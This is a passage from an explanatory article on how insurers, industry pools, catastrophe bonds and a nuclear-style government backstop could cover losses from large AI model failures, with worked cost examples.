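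Most customers would recover little by suing the developer. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability to a customer at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. CSIS says other developers offer comparable terms, with an exception for intellectual property claims. At the median rate of spending in Ramp's data, a business with 200 employees pays about $39,000 a year for AI. If a model failure cost that business $1 million, it could recover less than 4% of its loss, even if all its AI spending had gone to the developer at fault.

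OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered setting up captives, insurance companies that a business owns and funds to cover its own risks. EconoFact describes a similar plan for AI companies to set aside investors' money for lawsuits. Either plan could help a developer survive a bad year. But the developer would be using its own money, so it would bear the whole loss unless the captive also bought reinsurance, which is scarce for the same reasons as ordinary insurance.

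### Limits, pools and bonds

Leung and colleagues compare several ways to deal with the failure of a widely used model. They expect the simplest to arrive first, because companies can agree on them by contract, and a government backstop to arrive last. The table covers four remedies, including the limits on provider failures that they expect soon.

| Remedy | Who pays | What triggers payment | Main weakness |
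|---|---|---|---|
| Limit per provider event | The insurer up to a reduced cap, then the customer | Claims traced to one provider's failure | Most of a large loss stays with customers |
| Mutual pool | The members, who own it | Members' claims of an agreed kind | Members may all depend on the same model |
| Catastrophe bond | Investors | A measured event, such as a long outage | The trigger may not match the loss |
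| Government backstop | Taxpayers, above the industry's share | Official certification and a loss threshold | May encourage risk-taking |

A limit on what each policy pays per provider event keeps the insurer solvent. In the earlier mixed case, a trigger hits 3,000 of the 10,000 firms and costs about $3 billion, but the insurer has only $1 billion in reserve. If each policy paid at most $300,000 for a failure at a provider, the insurer would owe those firms $900 million and could still pay the $49 million for the year's unrelated failures. The 3,000 firms would have to cover the other $2.1 billion themselves. The insurer and its customers would also have to agree on what counts as one event. Customers could argue for years about whether wrong answers in March and April came from the same failure.

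In a mutual pool, companies in one industry own an insurer that covers them all. They pay routine claims from their own contributions and buy reinsurance for large ones. Leung and colleagues think this could work in industries whose members use AI in similar ways. Hospitals, for instance, can judge each other's safety controls better than an outside insurer can.

But similar hospitals are likely to buy similar software. Suppose 200 hospitals contribute a total of $3 million a year, and 120 of them use notes software built on the same model. A fault that costs each of those 120 $1 million would use up 40 years of contributions, even if the pool had no other claims. The pool could reduce this risk by admitting members that use other models, or by requiring a tested backup. Admitting companies from other industries would spread the risk further, but the members would know less about one another.

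A catastrophe bond brings in money from outside the insurance industry. Investors pay into a fund and receive interest. If a specified disaster happens, the insurer gets the money. If it doesn't, the investors get their money back. Many bonds use a parametric trigger, a measurement such as wind speed that anyone can check, so the insurer doesn't have to wait for each claim before it gets the money.

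AI has no accepted measurement for deciding when a bond should pay out. Leung and colleagues suggest using an outage, a suspension, a return to an older version or a set total of claims. A bond triggered by a suspension would have paid out when Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June 2026, although that caused no measured loss. A bond triggered by an outage would pay nothing if a model stayed online for a week and approved thousands of bad payments. A trigger based on total claims would match the loss much better, but it would be slow because early estimates can be far too low, as they were after NotPetya.

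Investors might also want a high return on a bond that covers AI losses. They like hurricane bonds partly because a storm in Florida rarely affects their other investments. A worldwide model failure could lower the share prices of AI companies and their customers on the same day the bond lost its value.

### The nuclear model

When private capital is insufficient, the remaining option is a government promise to pay losses above what private insurers can bear, called a backstop. The United States has had one for nuclear power since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which Congress has extended to 2065. Before the act, private insurers had refused to cover reactors at any price electricity companies could pay.

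The Act divides the cost of an accident into layers. Each operator's private insurance pays first. If that isn't enough, every reactor operator has to contribute, which gives each a reason to care how carefully the others run their plants. They contribute only after an accident, so the money doesn't sit idle in the meantime. CSIS describes the federal government as backing both layers, but the Act is less definite. It limits operators' liability and leaves Congress to decide how to compensate victims beyond the limit.

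CSIS proposes that Congress prepare a similar scheme for AI but introduce it in stages, once a national incident database has produced enough data to design it. It cites a rough plan by AIUC and its co-authors, in which private insurers would cover about $500 million and an industry fund would hold in the low tens of billions of dollars. If the fund held $20 billion and an AI failure cost $100 billion, insurers would pay $0.5 billion, the industry $20 billion and the government the remaining $79.5 billion. AIUC is an insurer, so it benefits from a small private share.

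CSIS acknowledges that the comparison with nuclear power has limits. The United States has roughly a hundred commercial reactors in known places under one regulator, and an accident at one does damage in one area. Companies, by contrast, have connected foundation models to millions of business processes, often without telling anyone. There are also far fewer developers than reactors to share the cost. If five developers split the $20 billion equally, each would owe $4 billion, perhaps in the same month that customers were abandoning their products.

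The government would also have to define in advance what it could certify as an AI catastrophe. CSIS says the law should specify the kind of failure, the size of the loss and which official decides. America's backstop for terrorism can already cover a cyberattack if the government certifies it as terrorism, but a provider's honest mistake wouldn't qualify. Merck's dispute over whether NotPetya was an act of war shows how long vague wording can delay a resolution. It ended in a settlement in January 2024, six and a half years after the attack.

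### Paying for someone else's risk

The main objection to a backstop is that it subsidises risk-taking. CSIS notes that AIUC and its co-authors criticise the terrorism scheme for this and cite evidence that it has made policyholders less careful. This is one reason CSIS prefers the nuclear model, in which the industry pays a large share before the taxpayer does.

Insurers and developers may bear a large share of a loss and still have too little financial reason to prevent it. Suppose the $100 billion failure has a 1% chance of happening each year, and developers could halve that chance with extra testing that costs $200 million a year. The testing would save society an average of $500 million a year, so it would be worth doing. But insurers and developers together would pay only $20.5 billion of the loss, so the testing would save them an average of just $102.5 million a year, about half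 of what it costs.

Removing the backstop wouldn't solve this problem, because no company can lose more than it owns. Even if courts held a developer with $30 billion in assets responsible for the whole $100 billion, the same testing would save it an average of only $150 million a year, so it would skip the testing too. In practice, its contracts limit its liability much further. The backstop therefore makes an existing problem somewhat worse, and the industry fund could reduce the problem if developers would otherwise pay almost nothing.

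The government could also charge developers for its guarantee, with a discount for those who pass independent tests. With a 1% chance each year of having to pay $79.5 billion, the guarantee is worth about $795 million a year. A free guarantee would increase risk from the first day if it led companies to test less or give up their backup systems. This could happen even if the optimists about AI insurance are right, in which case, CSIS says, the guarantee would never be used and the government would pay nothing.

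### A national promise and a worldwide loss

Price-Anderson was designed for an accident in one place, with the rest of the country intact and able to pay. A worldwide AI failure would hit the taxpayers as well. That is less of a problem for a rich country, because its government can spread the loss over time by borrowing tens of billions of dollars in a bad year and repaying them over decades. An insolvent insurer can't do that. Many governments borrowed heavily in 2020, when the pandemic hit nearly all of them at once. But this works only if the country's economy recovers and lenders expect that recovery.

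The bigger difficulty is that a national scheme protects mainly its own residents. Suppose 40% of the $100 billion loss falls in the United States. An American backstop might cover that $40 billion, but the other $60 billion would fall on countries that had no say in how the developer tested its model. France or Brazil could create its own backstop, but a small country with many users and no large developers would have nobody at home to charge for the industry layer. Its courts also might not be able to make a foreign developer pay.

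China is building a separate system. In March 2026, four government bodies issued guidelines for insuring priority technologies, including AI, with national risk reserves and trials in three regions. CSIS says the aim is to speed up the use of these technologies. The reserves could help companies in Shanghai after a model failure, but nothing in CSIS's description indicates that they would help a company in Nairobi that used the same model.

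Governments could share the cost, for example by charging every large developer a fee based on its worldwide sales and paying victims wherever they live. They would have to agree on the fee, which events trigger payment, and which official certifies them. That would be difficult even between friendly countries, and much harder after a disaster, when each government would know how much it stood to gain or lose.

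### What money can't replace

Compensation works when victims can use the money to repair or replace what they lost. After a regional disaster, they can hire electricians from the next province, but a worldwide failure might leave too few specialists for everyone, and larger payouts would mainly raise their fees. A government that expects this could pay in advance for things that money can't buy quickly, such as trained staff, spare equipment and paper procedures that people have practised.

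Money can't reverse some losses. A payment can support the family of a patient who died after a wrong dose, but it can't undo the death. It also can't restore medical records when no copy survives.

The deep-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio has called on governments to make AI companies buy liability insurance, as nuclear operators must. His reasoning, according to CSIS, is that insurers would inspect the companies before covering them, and the companies would have to invest in safety. This could prevent some disasters too large for any policy to cover, since the same careless testing might cause both small and large failures. But an insurer whose policy is capped at $500 million loses the same amount whether a disaster costs $1 billion or ends civilisation, so it has no extra financial reason to prevent the larger one.
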